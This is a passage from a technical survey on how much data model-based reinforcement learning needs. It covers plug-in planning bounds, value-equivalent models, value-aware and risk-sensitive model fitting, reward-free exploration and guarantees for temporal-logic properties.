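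The analyst never has to solve the altered MDPs, which are used only in the proof. The planner doesn't have to be exact either. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang allow any policy whose value in the estimated MDP is within some tolerance of the best policy's, and this adds at most 9/(1−γ) times the tolerance to the loss. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.0001 adds at most 0.009. Reducing the tolerance takes more computing time but no more data.

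The dependence problem doesn't arise in MDPs that run for a fixed number of steps and have a separate transition table for each step. A planner solves these MDPs backwards from the last step, so the values it computes for later steps don't use samples from the current step.

### The accuracies that the proofs cover

Later researchers mostly improved the proofs for the plug-in method rather than the method itself. The measures of their progress are the rate at which N grows and the largest ε for which the proof works. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller sample, so a theorem restricted to small ε gives no guarantee to an analyst who has little data.

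Kearns and Singh treated γ as fixed. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang write out the dependence on γ for phased Q-learning, the direct method that Kearns and Singh analysed, and get SA/((1−γ)⁷ε²), or 10¹³ samples in the running example. They credit Azar and colleagues (2013) with reducing the exponent on 1−γ from 7 to 3 for the plug-in method, but only for ε up to 1/√((1−γ)S). This limit is exactly 0.1 in the running example and smaller in larger systems. Because of it, the theorem always requires at least S²A/(1−γ)² samples, which is more than the number of entries in the table. The theorem therefore could not show that planning works with less data than a full model needs.

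Sidford and colleagues (2018) reached the same rate for ε up to 1 with a different algorithm, variance-reduced Q-value iteration, a direct method that explicitly controls the variance of its value estimates. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang used the absorbing MDP to extend the range to larger ε with plain frequencies and any planner. They concluded that earlier results for the plug-in method had been weak because of the analysis, not the method.

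Their proof still needed at least SA/(1−γ)² samples. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this minimum to SA/(1−γ), again ignoring logarithms. One of their algorithms adds a small random amount to every reward before planning. When two policies are almost tied in the estimated MDP, a tiny change in the data can change which one the planner chooses. The random amounts make such near-ties unlikely. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, then proved that the plug-in method is optimal over the same range without the random amounts. They also extended the analysis to long-run average reward, which has no discount factor.

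| Result | Method | Order of samples | Largest ε | Largest ε in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh | phased Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)⁷ε²) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Azar and colleagues | plug-in | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.1 |
| Sidford and colleagues | variance-reduced Q-value iteration | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 | 1 |
| Agarwal, Kakade and Yang | plug-in | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.2 |
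| Li and colleagues | plug-in, perturbed rewards | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Zurek and Chen | plug-in | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |

The result cannot be extended to larger errors, because the values span a range of only 1/(1−γ). In the running example, the optimal rate now holds from about 10 samples per pair, compared with 100 in the work of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang. According to Chen and colleagues, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess with fewer than about 1/(1−γ) samples per pair.

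These results also weaken the old case for direct methods. Kearns and Singh found that the two approaches need roughly the same amount of data. Chen and colleagues report that the plug-in method is optimal for every useful sample size, while standard variants of Q-learning need more data in some regimes. Direct methods still save memory because they don't store a table of transitions. It is an open question whether they can match the optimal rate in every regime without losing that advantage.

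### Why no method can do better in the worst case

The rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) is also a lower bound, up to constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues, who trace the proof to Azar and colleagues, begin with a two-state system. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the system stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves to the second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The value of the first state is 1 + γp + (γp)² + … = 1/(1−γp).

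Suppose the analyst must decide between two such systems with slightly different values of p. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the construction uses staying probabilities of about 0.9630 and 0.9674, which give values of 7.50 and 7.73. These values differ by more than 2ε, so any method that estimates the value to within 0.1 can tell the systems apart. But each sample only shows whether the system stayed or left, and the probabilities of leaving are 0.0370 and 0.0326. By the normal approximation, a test that is wrong at most 5% of the time in either case needs about 19,000 samples.

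The exponent 3 comes from two effects that partly offset each other. When p is close to 1 in this way, a small change in p changes the value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much, so estimating the value to within ε means estimating p to within about (1−γ)²ε. On the other hand, departures are rare, and the variance of a single observation is only about 1−γ. The number of samples is the variance divided by the square of the allowed error:

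N ≈ (1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

To extend this to S states and A actions, the proof copies the rewarding state S−1 times and gives each copy A actions. One action in each copy has the slightly higher staying probability, and the analyst has to find it to get a good policy. Samples from one state-action pair give no information about any other pair, so the analyst has to make roughly SA separate comparisons. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many similar distributions, completes the proof.

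Each row in this construction has only two possible next states, so the hard instance has about SA unknown probabilities. Its difficulty comes from the number of separate choices rather than from the S²A entries that a general transition model can have. The instance was also built to be difficult, and many real systems need far fewer samples.

### How much data the running example needs

With S = 1,000, A = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the rate gives

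1,000 × 10 / (0.1³ × 0.1²) = 10⁹ transition samples,

or 100,000 for each pair, again without constants and logarithms. Certifying the value of one controller from one start state took about 1.5 million.

A billion samples is about 100 times the number of free entries in the transition model, so at this accuracy the plug-in method doesn't save data relative to the size of the table. The saving appears when SA/((1−γ)³ε²) is smaller than S²A, which Agarwal, Kakade and Yang write as

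ε² ≥ 1/((1−γ)³S).

In the running example this means ε ≥ 1, or at least 10% of the range of the values. The table below shows the change for different values of ε. The last column gives the average total variation distance between an estimated row and a true row that is uniform over all 1,000 states.

| Allowed error ε | Samples per pair | Samples in total | Samples per free entry | Average error of a row |
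|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10⁹ | 100 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁷ | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 111 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 0.11 | 0.89 |

At ε = 3, the estimated rows have almost nothing in common with the true ones, although the rate still allows a policy whose value is within 3 of the best. Values range from 0 to 10, so such a policy may not be very useful. In larger systems, the saving also appears at useful accuracies. With ε = 0.1 and the same discount factor, it begins at 100,000 states. A system with a million states has about 10¹³ free entries, while the rate for planning is 10¹² samples.

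Even at ε = 0.1, the analyst couldn't use the accuracy of the rows to show that the values are accurate. A row error of 0.04 can shift the expected next value by up to 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, and the identity can multiply this shift by γ/(1−γ) = 9. A proof that used only the row errors would therefore bound the error in a policy's value at 3.6. The much smaller errors in the theorem depend on errors cancelling within each row.

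However, an analyst who has collected 10⁹ samples can't use these theorems to certify that the policy is within 0.1 of the best. The theorems require N to be at least c₀ times a logarithm divided by (1−γ)³ε², where c₀ is an unspecified "sufficiently large" constant.

Cruder arguments do have explicit constants. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang include a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, in which the best value in the estimated MDP differs from the true best value by at most

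(γ/(1−γ)²) × √(2 ln(2SA/δ)/N).

Limiting the error in the estimated values to 0.1 with δ = 0.05 takes about 2.1 × 10⁷ samples per pair, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ in total. This certifies only the estimate of the best value, not the policy. A policy that picks the best-looking action in each state can lose up to 2/(1−γ) times the error in the estimated values, or 20 times here. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 using this bound takes 400 times as many samples, or about 8 × 10¹³ in total.

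The lower bound also has explicit constants, which are small. The proof by Chen and colleagues implies that with 191 samples per pair, or 1.9 million in total, every method fails with probability at least 1/4 on some system of this size. The explicit bounds therefore leave a gap between about 2 million and 80 trillion samples. The rate of 10⁹ lies in this gap and is useful for predicting how the number of samples needed changes. Halving ε quadruples it, and doubling the number of states doubles it.

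An analyst who needs a numerical guarantee can plan with whatever data are available, then certify the chosen policy by direct simulation, which takes another 1.5 million transition samples. The guarantee for a fixed policy applies because the new runs were not used to choose it. The simulation certifies how well the policy performs, but not how much better another policy might be. Bounding that difference also requires an upper limit on the best achievable value, which algorithms that compute numerical intervals for MDPs can provide.

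## Learning only what the values depend on

The plug-in method stores a table of estimates for every transition probability, but the values computed from it depend only on certain averages over its rows. An analyst can try to estimate those averages accurately and accept errors in the individual probabilities. This matters most when the full table would not fit in memory, because any usable model must then leave something out.

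Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a criterion for what a model may leave out. It is based on the Bellman update, which is one step in the calculation of a policy's values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ],

where π picks the action a and the model draws the next state s′. Repeating the update converges to the policy's true values from any starting function. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if every policy in the one set gives the same update in both models for every function in the other. When both models have the same rewards, this means that they agree on the expected value of v at the next state.

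### Two models with the same values

Grimm and colleagues illustrate the idea with a three-state system, which can be pictured as a robot moving between a home room and two side rooms. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends at home. From either side room, it always returns home on the next step. At home it has two actions, a and b.

| Row for the home state | to home | to left room | to right room |
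|---|---|---|---|
| action a, true system | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| action a, alternative model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| action b, both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two side rooms have the same value, 1 + γV(home), because both lead straight home. The value of home therefore depends only on the probability of staying there. Every policy has the same values in both models. With γ = 0.9, for example, always choosing a gives home a value of 7.06, and always choosing b gives it 6.10. But action a leads to the right room 40% of the time in the alternative model and never in the true system.

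### How extra functions pin down the model

With the rewards known, each function v puts one linear equation on each row of the model P̂:

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over s′.

In the running example, matching one function for all ten actions gives 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 equations for 9,990,000 free entries, so up to 9,980,000 degrees of freedom remain. Each further function removes at most another 10,000. The equations are linear, so a model that is correct for two functions is also correct for every weighted sum of them. Only functions that are not weighted sums of those already matched shrink the set of equivalent models.

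The function that is 1 in the right room and 0 elsewhere has an expected value after action a of 0 in the true system and 0.4 in the alternative model, so adding it rules out the alternative. Adding a similar function for every state would fix every entry separately. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and all functions. In the running example, ten policies are enough to cover all policies, provided that for every state and action, at least one of the ten always takes that action in that state.

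### Matching only the values of policies

Planning doesn't require a model to give correct updates for every function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy in a chosen set have the same value function in the model as in the true system. For a single policy π with value function v_π, this means the model's update must leave v_π unchanged. The model may give wrong updates for other functions, including the values of other policies.

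This weaker condition is the limit of a family of conditions in which the model must reproduce the result of k updates. After k updates, the starting function has weight γᵏ. As k grows, this weight goes to zero and every starting function leads to v_π, so in the limit, requiring agreement for all starting functions is the same as requiring agreement on v_π.

The set of proper value equivalent models can stay large even when the models must match the values of every policy. In the three-room system, the two side rooms have equal values under every policy, so these values can't distinguish the alternative model from the true one. The same happens when part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on rewards, because a model can have any dynamics for that part. But if the value functions are varied enough, they give as many independent equations as there are unknown entries,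 and only the true model remains.

Any model that matches the values of all deterministic policies also ranks them correctly, so its best policy is also optimal in the true system. Grimm and colleagues show that leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee, since the missing policy might be the only optimal one. Practical algorithms match the values of only a few policies.

They tested the theory on Four Rooms, a small grid world with walls. For each of several values of k, they trained 120 models from random starting points for 500,000 iterations. With larger k, the trained models differed more from one another, and more of them were good enough to plan with. One model that matched the policies' values had many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow.

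### Fitting a model to values

Analysts usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the probabilities that make the observed transitions most likely. With unlimited data, this minimises the average over states and actions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) log( P(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) ).

No value function appears in this expression, so an error matters equally whether it mixes up two equivalent rooms or a dock and a collision. Farahmand and co-workers proposed value-aware losses instead, which measure the squared error in the expected value at the next state:

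( Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )².

The true V is unknown during training. According to Grimm and colleagues, Farahmand's group first used the worst case over a family of possible value functions. Farahmand's later method, IterVAML, uses the current estimate of V and refits the model as that estimate changes.

The choice of loss matters when the model cannot represent the true probabilities. Grimm and colleagues (2020) limit the home row of the three-room model to the form ((1−θ)/2, θ, (1−θ)/2), with one adjustable number θ for each action. They then fit it to the exact probabilities. The value-aware fit uses the function that is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere.

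| | P(stay home) under a | P(stay home) under b | Action the model favours | True value of always choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 0.6 | 0.4 | a | 7.06 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | b | 6.10 |
| Value-aware | 0.5 | 0.4 | a | 7.06 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of entering the left room exactly right but leads to the worse action. More data could not correct this, because the fit already uses the true probabilities. The value-aware model leads to the better action but estimates that action's value as 6.55 instead of 7.06, so the estimate would be a poor certificate.

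They compared the two kinds of fit on larger problems: Four Rooms with 68 states, a ball-catching game with 250 states, and balancing a pole on a cart. In the first two, they limited each action's transition table to a product of two thinner tables. With an inner dimension of 10, for example, Four Rooms would need 1,360 numbers per action instead of 4,624. For the pole, they used neural networks with a similar restriction. All the data came from a random policy. Across 30 runs per setting, planning with the value-equivalent models generally gave better policies, and the advantage was greatest under the tightest limits.

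MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, uses a related loss. Its model predicts rewards and values several steps ahead from an internal representation and doesn't have to reproduce the board or screen. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, the squared error in matching the current policy's values is at most a constant times a simplified version of this loss. The bound covers only that policy. When they added a loss term for the values of past policies, the median score on 57 Atari games improved by a small but significant amount.

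### Bias when transitions are random

Computing a value-aware loss exactly requires the expected value under both the model and the true system. Programs often replace each expectation with one random sample. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that the usual sampled losses can be lowest for a wrong model whenever the model is random.

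Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the model has to estimate that probability as q. The squared difference between a value sampled from the model and one sampled from the system is 100 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Its average is

100 × (0.6(1−q) + 0.4q) = 60 − 20q.

The correct model, q = 0.6, has an average loss of 48. The lowest loss is 40, at q = 1, where the model predicts a value of 10 instead of the correct 6. Even unlimited data would not correct this error, because more data makes minimizing the loss more likely to select q = 1.

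The error arises because the sampled loss also includes the variance of V under the model, and a model can lower that variance by predicting too narrow a distribution. Voelcker and colleagues draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. In the example, this moves the minimum back to q = 0.6. A deterministic model has no such variance, and they prove that a deterministic model can match the expected values exactly under certain continuity conditions. With only two possible next states, worth 0 and 10, a deterministic model could not predict the expected value of 6.

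MuZero also uses this loss to update its value estimates, which causes a second bias if the model is random. Even with a perfect model, the loss compares the value of one sampled next state with the value of another sampled independently. It therefore pulls the estimates for both states towards their average of 6, although the true values are 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and a standard method for the values.

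On 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected model loss gave the most accurate values except when transitions were nearly deterministic. On seven simulated control tasks, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped with humanoid bodies and made less difference with dog bodies. Deterministic models trained with an IterVAML-style loss did best overall on the humanoid tasks.

### A smaller model does not always need less data

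A value-aware model can save memory without reducing the number of samples needed. If the model is a full table, the observed frequencies already reproduce the average of V over the sampled next states, so they minimize the value-aware loss on those data. The remaining error is the sampling error of that average, which the plug-in method has too. The 2020 experiments gave both kinds of model the same data, so they mainly show how to use limited capacity well.

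In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) study a learner that starts with a probability distribution over possible MDPs and updates it after every run. Before each run, the learner draws an MDP from this distribution, replaces it with a simpler one that is approximately value equivalent, and follows the best policy for the simpler MDP. To show how performance improves with experience, they bound the regret, which is the total value lost compared with always using the best policy for the true MDP, averaged over the initial distribution.

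After K runs of H steps, their bound for a learner that matches all deterministic policies and their values is of order S√(ΓAK). If the learner matches only the best achievable value of each action, the bound is of order √(ΓSAHK), ignoring logarithms. Here Γ limits how much squared regret the learner accepts per unit of information gained. Dividing by K and setting the average loss per run to ε gives

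K ≈ ΓS²A/ε² to match all policies, and K ≈ ΓSAH/ε² to match only the best values.

With S = 1,000, H = 10 and the same Γ, the upper bound on the number of runs is 100 times lower for the narrower target, though the true difference could be smaller. Arumugam and Van Roy also assume that a finite Γ exists and leave the proof to later work. The bound for the narrower target grows with S at the same rate as the best known bound for a standard method for learning the true MDP. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that value equivalence saves data in a finite table.

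The analyst can save more data by accepting some permanent error. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of a system with many separate parts, where part n can contribute a reward of at most 1/n. A learner that ignores the later parts has much less to learn and loses little. In their general bound, the data requirement depends on how much information the simplified model must keep. The simplification adds at most 2H√D to the loss in every run, where D is the allowed squared error in a Bellman update. With H = 10, √D ≤ 0.005 keeps this extra loss to at most 0.1.

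Grimm and colleagues report two other sample guarantees, finite-sample error bounds for Farahmand's value-aware methods and regret bounds that Ayoub and colleagues derived for a related algorithm. The two papers by Grimm and colleagues describe which models are equivalent but contain no sample bound, and the 2021 paper lists the effect of approximation as unfinished work. Voelcker and colleagues prove which models minimise the losses on average, but their evidence of faster learning is experimental.

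### Equal averages can hide different risks

A controller with value 7 in the running example might earn 7 in every run, or 10 in 70% of runs and 0 in the other 30%. Both cases satisfy the certificate "value at least 7". A common way to measure the difference is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of runs. For the worst 5%, CVaR is 7 in the first case and 0 in the second.

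*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that a proper value equivalent model can leave out this difference completely. Its example has one state and two actions, and every policy has value 0. The risky action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, so with γ = ½ its total return is spread evenly between −2 and 2. The worst 5% of its runs average −1.9. In the model, both actions always give a reward of 0, so a planner meant to avoid large losses can't use it to tell which action is safer.

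"Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning" proves that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for objectives that depend on the average return alone. This doesn't limit its use for the probability of ever colliding, because every run scores 0 or 1 and the average determines the whole distribution. The restriction is serious when the size of a loss matters, as with damage costs or energy use.

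Kastner and colleagues' remedy is to require more of the model. A model that matches the full distribution of returns for every policy supports optimal planning for any risk measure, but learning such a model exactly is impractical because a distribution can have infinitely many degrees of freedom. They therefore let the analyst choose a few statistics to match, such as the mean and the variance. The guarantee then covers every risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant.

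In three small test systems, they matched the first two moments of the return (the averages of the return and of its square) for 1,000 random policies, then planned for the average of the worst half of runs. The resulting policies did better than those from proper value equivalent models in all three systems. The guarantee doesn't cover this improvement, because that risk measure is not a weighted sum of the two moments. They also tested an option-trading task with only 10,000 interactions. Adding their model to an existing algorithm improved results when the planner focused on roughly the worst 80% of runs or fewer, whereas the proper value equivalent model did poorly when the planner focused on the very worst runs. Their model's advantage over a maximum-likelihood model grew as they added irrelevant variables, which is some experimental evidence that it needs less data.

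### Properties added after the model

Suppose someone later declares the right-hand side room off limits. In the true model, the robot never enters it under "always a". In the alternative model, the robot eventually enters it with probability 1, because every step from home has a 40% chance of leading there. The alternative model matches the value and the full distribution of returns of every policy for the original reward, but its error in the probability of entering the room is as large as possible.

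The error could just as easily go the other way. If the alternative were the true system, fitting a model to the original reward could lead us to certify that the robot never enters a room it is sure to enter. The equations only force the model's errors to cancel when weighted by the values used in fitting. A new property has its own value function w, and the errors are guaranteed to cancel when weighted by w only if w is a weighted sum of the matched functions and a constant.

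The delivery robot's two doorways are a milder example of the same problem. Both give a collision probability of 1/19, but the robot passes the doorway an average of 1.05 times per run with one and 1.32 times with the other. A model fitted only to collisions could therefore be wrong about battery use by about 25%.

An analyst who knows the later properties in advance can include their value functions in the fit. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the original transition samples as well as the fitted model. The samples still record which side room the robot entered, so the analyst can fit a new model to them if they include enough visits to the states that matter for the new property.

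## Learning the whole transition model once for every later question

Old samples can answer a new question only if enough of them come from the states and actions it depends on. An analyst who can't predict the later questions has no value functions to fit, so the cautious choice is to make every row of the transition model accurate in advance. This takes far more data than the other approaches, but it can be worth it.

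Suppose the delivery robot will work in an office building, and its owner can test it only in the week before the tenants move in. The owner wants to know the collision probability. Later, the insurer asks about the cost of damage, the tenants ask how often the robot blocks the doorway, and a safety committee declares one room off limits. The owner may also install a controller written after the test week. With a transition model that is accurate in every row, the owner can compute the answers to all of these questions, and everyone involved can inspect the same table.

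Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a related case for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want a safety guarantee to rest on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, not what the outputs cause. An explicit model also lets auditors examine its assumptions. They expect specifications to be hard to write, so they allow several at once, or a probability distribution over them. They think collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. An accurate world model suits this approach because it stays useful when the specification changes.

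Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model only as detailed as the specification and the system's operating environment require. When behaviour is too complex to predict, as human behaviour is, the model can list possibilities, and the verifier must then check all of them. The amounts of data below are for a more ambitious goal, a single table accurate enough to answer any later question about its states.

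### What an accurate table costs

The L1 error η of a row is the sum of the absolute errors of its entries, which is twice the total variation distance. With n samples, the estimate of an entry p has a standard error of at most √(p/n). The average absolute error is no larger than the standard error, so the expected L1 error of a row with entries p₁, …, p_S is at most

√(p₁/n) + … + √(p_S/n) ≤ √(S/n).

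The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when every entry is 1/S. Setting √(S/n) equal to η gives n = S/η² samples for one row, so the whole table needs S²A/η².

High confidence adds little to this. Replacing one sample changes the L1 error of a row by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of this kind, then implies that with probability at least 1−δ, every row has an L1 error of at most

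( √S + √(2 ln(SA/δ)) ) / √n.

In the running example, √S is 31.6 and the confidence term is only 4.9.

The simulation lemma converts row errors into value errors. It follows from the identity used for the plug-in method, V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V. Each row of P̂ − P sums to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every value leaves the product (P̂ − P)V unchanged. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size, so each one-step error is at most η/(2(1−γ)). The inverse can multiply this by 1/(1−γ), which gives

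|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ γη / (2(1−γ)²).

The derivation works for any policy and any reward between 0 and 1, including a reward chosen after seeing the data. Unlike the argument for the plug-in method, it doesn't rely on errors cancelling, so it needs more samples.

With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 45η. Keeping the value error to 0.1 therefore requires η ≈ 0.0022, and the rate gives about 2 × 10⁸ samples for each state and action, or 2 × 10¹² in total. This total is about 200,000 samples per free entry, 2,000 times the 10⁹ samples given by the planning rate, and more than a million times the 1.5 million used to certify one controller.

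These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but including the confidence term only raises the total from 2.0 to 2.7 trillion samples, which is guaranteed to be enough. This approach also improves on the explicit planning bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. Limiting every value error to 0.05 ensures that the chosen policy is within 0.1 of the best, and takes about 1.1 × 10¹³ samples, whereas the Hoeffding bound requires 8 × 10¹³ for the same guarantee. The advantage is limited to fairly small systems because the number of samples needed per row grows with S. Above roughly 11,000 states, the Hoeffding bound requires fewer samples.

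A similar argument covers runs with a time limit and no discount. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model is wrong with probability at most e at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−e)ⁿ. For a table with L1 error η in every row, one can pair the true and estimated systems so that their next states differ with probability at most η/2. The first n steps then agree with probability at least (1−η/2)ⁿ, so the probability of any property decided within n steps differs between the two systems by at most nη/2. For 50 steps and η = 0.0022, the error is at most 0.055, which is too large for a robot that collides in one run out of 19, or about 0.053 of runs. Reducing it to 0.01 takes η = 0.0004, or about 6 × 10¹³ samples.

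All of this assumes a generative model. Someone who can only watch one long run has to wait for the rare states. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) determined, up to logarithmic factors, how long that run must be to learn the whole chain. The length must depend on the fraction of time the chain spends in its rarest state and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the chain is. If the rarest state takes up one step in a million, collecting 2 × 10⁸ samples of its row takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) gives minimax results for systems with actions, where the number of samples needed again depends on how well the process mixes.

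### Rewards revealed after the data

The simulation lemma shows that a certain amount of data is enough to answer every later question, but it leaves open whether a better method could need much less. Jin and co-workers studied this question in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner first collects runs of H steps without seeing any reward. It is then given a reward function, possibly one designed to expose gaps in the data, and must find a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data. The same data set must work for any number of such reward functions.

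Every run begins in the start state, so the learner has to learn how to reach the other states. For each state and each step, it sets a temporary reward given only for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that collect this reward. It then follows a random mixture of all these policies and records the transitions. Once the real reward is specified, the learner plans with the observed transition frequencies, as in the plug-in method.

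Some states are so hard to reach that learning their rows would take an impractical amount of data. The algorithm ignores a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below ε/(2SH²), which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ for S = 1,000, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. These states affect the value from the start state so little that it is still accurate to within ε for every policy and every reward. But their learned rows may be completely wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor's question about whether the robot can get out of a stairwell that it almost never enters.

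Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the number of runs is H⁵S²A/ε² plus S⁴AH⁷/ε. Theorists tend to focus on the ε² term because it dominates when ε is small enough, but with the numbers above, that term is 10¹⁴ runs and the other is 10²¹. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* replaces the many separate searches with one search that favors rarely visited states and actions. The terms in its bound are H³S²A/ε² and H⁴S²A/ε, each 10¹² runs here.

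All of these bounds still contain a factor of S², which Jin and colleagues prove is unavoidable. Their hard case starts from a system with one start state and many end states, where each action leads to all the end states with nearly equal probability. With 1,000 end states, for example, action a might give 500 of them a probability of 0.0011 each and the other 500 a probability of 0.0009 each, while action b gives every end state 0.001. The learner doesn't know which states are more likely under a.

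Action a has an average reward of 0.55 if the reward is later set to 1 in exactly the likelier states, and 0.45 if it is set to 1 in exactly the others. Action b averages 0.5 in both cases. If the reward were announced in advance, the learner could count how often a leads to a rewarded state, and a few hundred samples would usually show which action is better. If the reward is announced only after sampling, the learner has to classify each end state as likelier or less likely. After 100,000 samples of a, the likelier states have appeared about 110 times each and the others about 90 times, with a random spread of about 10, so the learner would still misclassify some of them.

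The two rows differ by 0.1 in L1 error, and S/η² for S = 1,000 and η = 0.1 is also 100,000. The formal proof shows that near-optimal policies for suitably chosen rewards would identify the true row among exponentially many candidates. A version of Fano's inequality then gives a rate of S/ε² for each action. The proof doesn't directly show that the learner must know the row to a given L1 error.

The other factor of S comes from copying this system. A binary tree of known, deterministic moves leads from the start to about S/4 junctions, and each junction has its own unknown rows leading to the shared end states. A later reward can give 1 at any one junction, so a good policy must go there and then choose the right action. The learner therefore needs enough data at every junction, but each run passes through only one. The end states also keep giving reward until the run stops, so a wrong choice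 loses about H times as much reward and the rows must be H times as accurate. Altogether, any method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² runs.

In the running example with H = 10, this is 10¹¹ runs, or 10¹² transition samples. The simulation lemma gave 2 × 10¹². Neither figure includes constants, and stopping after 10 steps is not quite the same as discounting by 0.9, so the close agreement is partly luck. But it shows that the simulation lemma's estimate isn't too large by a factor of S on the hardest systems. The lower bound applies to every method, including those that never build a table, so this much data is needed because the method must answer questions about every possible reward.

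This construction uses the same transition probabilities at every step. If the probabilities can change from step to step, there are H tables to learn, and Ridel and Cohen prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the lower bound rises to H³S²A/ε² runs. They let the learner wait at the root of the tree before leaving. The departure time determines when the learner reaches a junction, and therefore which table it samples, so each run gives information about only one table. A later reward can then require departure at a particular step, by rewarding each step of waiting until then and making any other departure time reduce the total reward by at least 1. The learner must prepare for H/4 possible departure times, which adds a factor of order H. Earlier algorithms by Ménard and co-workers already achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

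These powers of H depend partly on how one measures the error. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total reward of a run to 1 and keep the transition probabilities the same at every step. They get an upper bound of

SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

runs, multiplied by logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound. The horizon almost disappears, but S²A stays. As in the calculation for a single row, the confidence term is added to S instead of multiplying it, so making δ much smaller costs little in a system with many states.

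The lower bounds also assume that the reward can be anything. If the reward comes from a moderately long list that the analyst knows beforehand, the factor of S disappears.

### Guarantees for a whole temporal logic

Engineers who verify systems often state properties in a temporal logic, such as computation tree logic (CTL), instead of as rewards. CTL can express conditions on a state, such as "the robot can still reach its dock", that depend only on which transitions exist. A CTL property of a run combines such conditions, as in "the robot can still reach its dock until it has delivered the parcel". Each condition holds in some set of states, so however long the formula is, the property requires the run to stay inside one set until it reaches another.

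A guarantee for all of CTL therefore only has to cover properties of this form. They have no discount and no time limit, so something else must replace 1−γ in the bound. For the property of reaching a target, let R be the set of states from which the target is still reachable but not yet reached. Let c be the smallest probability, over all states in R, of leaving R within ℓ steps. Once a run leaves R, it has either reached the target or can no longer reach it.

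Suppose every row has an L1 error of at most η and the estimated table has zeros in the same places as the true one. Each block of ℓ steps then adds an error of at most ℓη, and the probability that a run is still undecided shrinks by a factor of at least 1−c per block. The total error is at most

ℓη × (1 + (1−c) + (1−c)² + …) = ℓη/c.

The ratio ℓ/c acts like an effective horizon. When the delivery robot always goes fast, the undecided states are the corridor and the doorway. From the corridor, the robot leaves these states within two steps with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and from the doorway the probability is higher. The error in the collision probability is therefore at most 2η/0.76, or about 2.6η, so an L1 error of 0.0038 in each row is small enough to estimate the collision probability to within 0.01.

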